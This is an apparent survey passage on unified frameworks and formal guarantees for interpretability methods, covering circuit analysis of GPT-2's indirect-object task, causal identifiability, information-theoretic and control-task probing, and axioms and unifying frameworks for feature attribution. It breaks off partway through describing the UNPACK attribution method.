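# Unified frameworks and formal guarantees for interpretability methods

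## What interpretability methods claim and what a guarantee would say

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the computation it performs. That computation results from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters. Researchers have many tools for studying it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces these tools to research communities, chiefly in language processing and computer vision, that worked on related questions separately. Two kinds of theoretical work try to organize the tools. Unified frameworks describe several of them in one mathematical language so that their results can be compared. Formal guarantees are theorems or computer-checked certificates that establish, under stated assumptions,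 how an explanation relates to the network it explains.

### Networks and four families of method

A network is a chain of $L$ layers. Given an input $x = a^{(0)}$, each layer computes $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ for $l = 1, \dots, L$, and the output is $y = a^{(L)}$. The vector $a^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ for that input. Anyone who has the parameters can read every activation, and can also overwrite one partway through the computation and run the remaining layers from there.

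Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. Leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer adds to what is already there:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(r_{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(r_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(r_{l-1})).$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. The running sum $r_l$ is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can describe what a single head contributed to it.

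Four families of method appear throughout the literature, each with its own question:

- Probing: can a small classifier, the probe, read a given property off the activations at some layer?
- Feature attribution: how much did each part of the input contribute to the output?
- Circuit analysis: which components, connected in which way, carry out a given behaviour?
- Causal intervention: how does the output change when somebody overwrites some of the activations?

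The last two overlap in practice, since researchers mostly find circuits by intervening, but a circuit is a claim about structure, while an intervention is an experiment. Patching means overwriting activations with other values. It is called an interchange intervention when the new values come from running the model on a second input and the researcher compares the result with the prediction of a proposed algorithm. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, to find the parts that they then probe, patch or assemble into circuits.

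### Indirect object identification

Much of this work uses one small test task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary".

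They scored the model by its logit difference, meaning its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the task. The two figures are compatible because the 99.3% only compares the two names, and a third word may still score higher than both.

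The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced every attention head activation outside it with that activation's average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average logit difference then came within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

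Knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else compensated. A cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did, even though it lacked parts the model can fall back on. Matching the model's performance is evidently different from matching its mechanism, so a score for performance can wrongly rank circuits on how well they capture the mechanism.

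### Estimands and identifiability

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers vocabulary from causal inference for this kind of gap. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a researcher's question. For the IOI circuit, one estimand is the average logit difference when only the circuit runs. Whether some other set of heads would do equally well is a different estimand, and the 87% figure gives no information about it.

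Some estimands cannot be determined from the available evidence, however much of it one collects. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart using the available interactions with the model. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and different values for different classes. Knowing its value is then enough to determine the class, but not which hypothesis in that class is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the statistical version of this condition, which requires distinct parameters to produce distinct distributions over what one can observe.

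Suppose an autoencoder, a pair of functions that compresses data into a few coordinates and then reconstructs it, has a coordinate 1 that tracks speech and a coordinate 2 that tracks music. A second autoencoder could use the sum and difference of those coordinates and undo the mixing when it reconstructs, with identical error on every input. Low error therefore cannot determine what "coordinate 1" stands for. With extra assumptions or more varied data, a theorem may narrow the set of possible solutions, often until their coordinates differ only in order and units (permutation and rescaling).

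How small the class must be depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier still works after any affine change of coordinates (a linear map plus a shift). Steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) requires identifying only the concept's subspace. Editing single pieces of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates.

### Three levels of causal question

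The same paper sorts interpretability questions by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at a higher one. The paper's running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused ($y = 1$) or complied ($y = 0$), records a representation $h$ at some layer, and checks whether $h$ predicts refusal, meaning $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that drives both the activations and the refusal.

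At the level of intervention, the researcher sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$, runs the remaining layers, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the baseline $p(y)$, where $do$ marks the imposed value. If refusals become more common, the result shows that intervening on $h$ changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that $h$ is the only refusal mechanism, because other routes may also produce refusal, and it does not guarantee how the model will respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals.

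A counterfactual question concerns a single run of the model. Suppose a jailbreak worked on a prompt $x_0$, with recorded representation $h_0$ and harmful answer $y_0$. The counterfactual question is which representation $\tilde h$ would have made the model refuse $x_0$. A correct answer supports a claim only about this run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, an explicit account of how the variables determine one another.

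Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the background factors that produced the observed run, change the variable, and recompute with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals. This seems too strict for questions about raw activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same parameters and random seed, which leaves no background factors to infer. Counterfactual claims are harder to establish when they concern a concept ("had the model recognised the request as harmful"), because researchers must first decide which activations carry the concept and what else should stay fixed. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

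Its classification of the four families comes out roughly like this:

| Family | What the method estimates | Level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Whether a classifier can separate cases with the property from cases without it | Association | Whether the network uses the property |
| Feature attribution | Sensitivity of the output to parts of one input, relative to a chosen baseline | Association | How the network behaves on other inputs |
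| Circuit analysis | Effect on a behaviour of knocking out components | Intervention | Whether another circuit would do as well |
| Causal intervention | Change in the output after overwriting activations | Intervention | Whether the component is necessary, and whether the effect holds on other prompts |

Attribution is a borderline entry. Several attribution methods do alter the input, and elsewhere the paper counts changes to a prompt as interventions.

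Published claims are often stronger than the evidence for them. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models grade 186 claims from 50 papers, and in 53.5% of the scorable claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. Excusing naming habits such as "the circuit" lowered this to 47%. The models agreed only moderately with each other. The figure measures how claims are worded, so a paper that overstates its evidence may still be right about the network.

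In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that the problem is unstated assumptions. A high faithfulness score measures the result of an intervention, but they argue that a causal claim also needs a reason why that result singles out one mechanism. They list three assumptions for patching: the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the behavioural score reflects the property of interest. The backup heads in GPT-2 small clearly violate the second. None of the ten papers they hand-picked for an audit had a section devoted to such assumptions. A follow-up on 30 papers also found none, but it is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section.

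### Kinds of guarantee

The IOI study also shows why even careful testing falls short of proof. The 0.46 gap is a difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out. Wang and colleagues also wanted a stricter property, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. There are far too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and subsets made of whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search found subsets with a discrepancy as large as 3.09, against a total of 3.56.

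A guarantee has to cover the cases nobody tried. The main kinds are these:

- Uniqueness or recovery: the evidence and the assumptions leave one answer, or one stated equivalence class of answers, and in the case of recovery a method finds it.
- Faithfulness over a whole set of inputs: explanation and network agree, within a stated tolerance, on every input in the set.
- Minimality: the explanation contains nothing it could do without.
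- Stability: small changes in how somebody produced or tested the explanation, for instance in the patched values, do not overturn it.
- A bound on performance: the network's accuracy on a given distribution of inputs is provably no lower than some number.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines faithfulness over a set $\mathcal{Z}$ as $\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$ for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$, where $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it fixed, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. It also distinguishes four grades of minimality. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain some component whose removal makes it unfaithful, and the strongest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist. One kind of guarantee does not imply the others. For example, taking the whole network as the circuit explains nothing, even though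 that circuit is perfectly faithful on every input.

### Linear directions and description length

Uniqueness theorems have to assume something about how networks store information. A common choice is the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. Adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations $h(x)$ pushes the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept, and the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present for input $x$. In the strong version, every concept works this way, so activations are approximately weighted sums of such directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. In the weak version, only some concepts do. Successful steering along single directions supports the weak version, but researchers have found representations that no single direction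 captures, which counts against the strong version. A theorem that assumes the strong version therefore applies to real networks only to the extent that this approximation is accurate.

Minimality, for its part, needs a measure of size, and counting components is only one option. The minimum description length principle counts bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents its simplest form, the two-part code: among the candidate models of some data, prefer the one that minimises

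$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the number needed to state the data for someone who already has the model. For example, a string of 10,000 binary digits in which a fifth are 1s, with no other pattern, takes 10,000 bits to write out. The model "each digit is 1 with probability one fifth" takes about 14 bits to state and shortens the data to about 7,220 bits, since the best code for data under a probabilistic model has length $-\log_2 P(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$. A model that lists the whole string needs all 10,000 bits in the first term, so it saves nothing overall.

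*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) applies the formula to explanations by treating the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. The first term then measures how complex the explanation is, and the second measures how much correction it needs to match the network. The first term is less well defined, because probability theory fixes the code for the data but nothing comparable fixes the code for the models. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. For neural networks, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that one must first round the parameters to some precision, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two terms. Two people who measure simplicity in bits can therefore rank the same two explanations differently unless they have agreed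 on a code beforehand.

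## Probing and usable information

Probing yields associations in the sense of the causal hierarchy, so we should not expect it to show what information a network uses. Even the weaker claim that a layer "contains" some information needs a careful definition, because the obvious definition makes the claim nearly empty.

### From activations to an accuracy figure

The researcher freezes the network, runs it on labelled inputs, and records an activation $h_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each. A linear probe turns an activation into probabilities for the possible labels,

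$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where the softmax rescales a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, so that the correct labels get high probability. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs that the training did not include.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers on top of its word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. After training on 39,832 sentences, a linear probe on the first layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

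Most words have the same tag nearly every time they occur, so a probe would score well if it only recognised the word, which is already in the network's input, and looked up its usual tag. Such a figure therefore does not by itself show that the layer encodes part of speech, though researchers usually interpret it that way.

### What the data-processing inequality implies

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this worry into a theorem. They take the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between activations $h$ and a property $Y$,

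$$I(h; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about $Y$ in bits and $H(Y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. The data-processing inequality states that no function of some data can have more mutual information with $Y$ than the data itself. A network's activations are a function of its input $X$, so $I(h(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$ at every layer.

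If no two inputs produce the same activations, the inequality also runs the other way, because some function $h^{-1}$ recovers the input:

$$I(X;Y) \ge I(h(X);Y) \ge I(h^{-1}(h(X));Y) = I(X;Y).$$

If each sentence has a unique vector at a given layer, that layer holds exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does, and no probe is needed to show this. Pimentel and colleagues consider the uniqueness assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, though they ignore rounding. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it would also apply to a network with random weights.

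A second consequence is that anyone who wants to estimate the mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's average loss on held-out data estimates an upper bound on $H(Y \mid h)$, and the bound gets tighter as the probe gets better. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure in the activations and one that learns the task itself.

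Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment suggests that mutual information is the wrong target. They compared multilingual BERT, a transformer language model, with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because the word can be recovered from the activations. But BERT had the higher estimate in only five languages, and in Turkish its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The probes, trained on finite data, had not extracted all the available information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous notion of "ease of extraction".

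### Information for a limited predictor

One candidate already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each $f \in \mathcal{V}$ maps an input, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), to a probability distribution over $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that the family can reach,

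$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

and the $\mathcal{V}$-information is the improvement that $X$ makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, which keeps the quantity from going negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the definition reduces to mutual information. If it contains linear predictors with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the definition reduces to the variance of $Y$ times the $R^2$ of linear regression (the share of variance explained).

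Two fair coin flips show how far the two notions can diverge. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be their XOR, which is 1 when they differ. Together the flips determine $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit, although each flip alone gives 0 bits, as *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) points out. A linear predictor computes a score $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and assigns $Y=1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\ell(z) = \log_2(1+e^{z})$, its average loss over the four equally likely inputs is

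$$\tfrac14\left[\ell(z_{00}) + \ell(z_{11}) + \ell(-z_{01}) + \ell(-z_{10})\right].$$

Since $\ell$ is convex, this average is at least $\ell$ of the average argument. The four arguments sum to zero for any weights, because $z_{00} + z_{11} = z_{01} + z_{10}$, so the loss is at least $\ell(0) = 1$ bit. A predictor that ignores the flips and gives each outcome probability 1/2 achieves this loss, so the information usable by a linear predictor is 0.

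(Accuracy would give a different impression here. The linear rule "answer 1 unless both flips are 0" gets three of the four inputs right, but any confidence placed in it costs at least as much on the fourth as it saves on the other three.)

Suppose a layer also computes the product $x_1x_2$. The XOR equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which is linear in $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, so a linear predictor can achieve a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, while mutual information stays at 1. Xu and colleagues give decryption as a practical example. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality because the computation adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

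Xu and colleagues also prove that an estimate of $\mathcal{V}$-information from $N$ samples is probably close to the true value, with an error bound that typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows with the complexity of the predictor family. For linear predictors whose inputs, targets and weights all have length at most 1, the bound is 0.35 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) at 95% confidence with 10,000 samples, although the $\mathcal{V}$-information itself cannot exceed 0.5 nats. With a million samples, the bound falls to 0.035 nats.

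### How strong a probe may be

The definition leaves the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ open. A family that is too weak misses information that is present, while one that is too strong can perform the network's computation itself. The same trade-off applies to alignment maps.

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn on its own. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity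 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second is more selective (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

Critics have questioned what the control measures. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorisation should count against a probe, given that much of knowing a language is memorising words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on the random tags. This made it appear the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence suggested the opposite. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that the control is irrelevant when no word occurs in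 both the training and the test data.

These objections seem to apply more to one particular control than to the idea of using controls, since researchers can build a control for whatever shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position. The real probes still have a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than the control. The average difference is 0.263 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 0.284 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

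Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, leave the probe unrestricted and charge for the effort instead. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code she sends a first block of $n_1$ labels at full price, $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on what Bob has so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat:

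$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid h_i)}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of blocks, and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. A probe that needs many examples compresses the early blocks badly, which lengthens the total code. This method doesn't require choosing a code for the probe's weights, which is one of the arbitrary choices in the two-part version of description length. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the code lengths were 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random ones. A second code, which encodes the weights explicitly, gave 85 and 470. The code lengths changed little across ten probe sizes, whereas accuracy-based comparisons did change. However, as Hewitt and several co-authors later pointed out, someone still has to choose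 the family of probes that Alice and Bob train.

That later paper deals with a different problem. Suppose a layer encodes only the parts of speech that the word alone does not settle, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. It would score worse than the plain word embedding, because ambiguous words are rare, and a researcher comparing the scores would conclude that the layer has nothing to offer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore train one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the activations, and take the difference. This estimates how much usable information the activations add to the baseline:

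$$I_{\mathcal{V}}\big((B, h) \to Y\big) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y).$$

With the word embedding as baseline, ELMo's two layers add 0.22 and 0.20 bits about part of speech, compared with 0.20 and 0.16 from the plain difference in scores. Most of the part-of-speech information that had seemed to fade in the deeper layers of RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, was information the embedding already supplied. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, which seems the most sensible reading of a linear probe. They decline to name a correct family.

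### Floors and ceilings

None of this gives a scale for reading a single score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. Let $O$ be some restricted part of the input $X$, chosen to suit the question. The floor and the ceiling are the best $R^2$ anyone could reach from $O$ and from $X$:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \rho_X^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

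The gap $\rho_X^2 - \rho_O^2$ is the headroom, and a probe that scores $R_h^2$ has recovered the share

$$U = \frac{R_h^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_X^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

The ceiling puts the data-processing inequality to work as a yardstick, since no probe on the activations can exceed it.

Garg first tested this where both the floor and the ceiling can be computed. Small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, received the results of several simulated studies along with each study's sampling variance, and had to estimate the underlying effect. To weight the studies well, a model must infer how much their true effects differ, which is not in its input. The probe target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on that hidden quantity, and $O$ was the list of sampling variances. When the data shifted so that sampling noise dominated, the largest model's prediction error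 rose twelvefold and its probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The data had become less informative, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The activations still captured about as much of what was left, with the recovered share going from 78% to 82%. Conditional probing alone would have missed this, because its gain roughly halved (0.58 to 0.31, using linear decoders).

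Garg then computed floors for four published studies of language models. Here $O$ is a surface description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences in a place name. The table gives some of the results, measured by $R^2$ for places and by accuracy for the rest. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
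|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (Llama-2 7B / 70B) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Coordinates within New York City (7B / 70B) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Othello square: black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translation claims, after training on number comparisons (Llama-2 13B and 70B) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
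| User's age group, from a conversation (Llama-2-Chat 13B) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |

The New York scores could come from borough names and numbers in the strings. The age probe does no better than word counts, but its conversations came from models role-playing users of a given age, so the wording was meant to reveal the age. That result leaves open whether the model represents its user's age. The Othello floor for black, white or empty squares uses who placed each disc but doesn't compute which discs have flipped, and it still beats the linear probe. Part of the −30% comes from allowing Garg's floor to use nonlinear decoders. With linear decoders for both the floor and the probe, the figure is −7%, which supports the same conclusion less strongly.

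In these language-model cases, letter-sequence counts nearly determine a short string, so with unlimited decoders the floor would rise to the ceiling and Pimentel and colleagues' objection would apply again. Garg acknowledges that $O$ in principle holds the same information as the input, and that the floor measures what certain decoders can learn from $O$ with the probe's own training data. The ceiling is also a guess outside Othello. Garg sets it to 1, which lowers the recovered share, and a stronger floor decoder would lower that share further. The comparison is useful, but the theorem about floors and ceilings fully covers only the simulated studies.

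### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe result can guarantee that a specified family of predictors recovers a property from a layer, within a stated error, on inputs like those sampled. A poor result does not show that the property is absent. The XOR case is one example, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses the same point for linear probes. A good result is not evidence that the network uses the property, whichever family or baseline is chosen.

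In practice, probes can recover information that has little effect on a model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had picked the wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a word's category could often be linearly decoded reasonably well from Qwen3 14B, but intervening on the corresponding directions only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

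In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of that difference is expected because the shared features were selected partly for their effect on the output. On held-out statements, the difference narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

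A model can also use information that is hard to decode with a probe. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that middle-layer activations at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them did not change the prediction because the count had already moved to a separate summary token.

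## Feature attribution and its impossibility theorems

Feature attribution scores the parts of a single input, whereas probing tests what the activations encode. These parts, called features, are pixels, words or table columns, not the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that nobody has true scores to check the methods against. Much of the theory therefore starts from axioms, which are properties that a reasonable score should have.

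### Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and two axioms

Two of the most common methods compare the input $x$ with a baseline $b$, such as an all-black image. For a set $S$ of features, let $x_S$ be the input in which the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take their values from $b$. With $p$ features in total, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{j\}}) - f(x_S)\big].$$

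The weight is the probability that $S$ is the set of features before $j$ in a random ordering. So if we switch the features from baseline to actual values one at a time in random order, $\phi_j$ is the average change in the output when we switch $j$. SHAP, the usual software for computing $\phi_j$, also averages over baselines from the training data. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^p$ sets, so SHAP usually uses a sample of them.

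Integrated Gradients moves all the features together along the straight line from $b$ to $x$ and adds up the slope in direction $j$ on the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ for $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1, so each Shapley value is 1/2. Integrated Gradients assigns $\int_0^1 \alpha^2 d\alpha = 1/3$ to the first feature and $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2 d\alpha = 2/3$ to the second.

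In both cases the scores add up to 1, the change in the output, as the completeness axiom requires: $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(b)$, with an average over baselines if there are several. The linearity axiom requires that in a model without interactions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP satisfies both axioms and that Integrated Gradients does too if $f$ is smooth enough. Together the axioms determine the score in any model without interactions, where it is $f_j(x_j) - f_j(b_j)$, but not in models with interactions, as the example shows. Shapley values are the unique solution to a longer list of axioms, but uniqueness does not guarantee that users can answer the question they have in mind with the score.

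### Attempts at a common framework

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple function $g$ to the network $f$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear functions, $\xi$ is a random perturbation of the input, and the loss $\ell$ penalises disagreement between $f$ and $g$ on the perturbed input. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood, and the coefficients of $g^*$ give the scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

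| Method | How it perturbs the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Adds Gaussian noise whose size tends to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Scales the whole input by a factor that tends to 1 | Slopes |
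| LIME | Switches random features off, with weights from an exponential kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches random features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one random feature at a time | Outputs |

Two methods can disagree about a prediction without a bug in either, because they approximate the network in different neighbourhoods. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ achieves over all inputs. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ in another. This follows almost directly from the definition of $d$, and it is a practical reason to choose the neighbourhood before the method. If $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, then $d = 0$ and a local explanation can recover the whole model. The framework does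 not cover several well-known methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare feature attribution with data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores parts of the network such as attention heads. They argue that all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For example, masking a pixel, retraining without one example and patching one head are all perturbations. Researchers have also defined Shapley values for pixels, training examples and neurons.

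This classification has no theorem behind it, but it helps people anticipate problems. Removing pixels one at a time misses interactions between them, and so does removing training examples one at a time. Removing components one at a time has the same problem, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show. The scores still estimate different quantities, because removing a training example and retraining produces a different network, while masking a pixel leaves the network unchanged.

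*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) goes further and computes three kinds of answer from one graph. Its method, UNPACK, assumes that every transformer component reads from the additive residual stream. It also assumes that attention heads and MLPs share the form $\phi(S)U$, where the scores $S$ determine how strongly the component selects each of the values $U$. A head selects among token positions, and an MLP among its neurons.

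UNPACK records these selections in a single run and holds them fixed, which makes the connections between components linear. It starts with each component's contribution to the predicted token's raw score. It passes this credit back to the values the component selected, then to the earlier components that produced or selected those values, until the credit reaches the input tokens. The connection strengths show which components interact, the paths show the routes the credit takes, and the total credit at each token gives a feature attribution.

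Chen and colleagues tested each of these separately:

- Interactions: in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores predicted how much damage it did to cut a component's connections. Rank correlations within layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.
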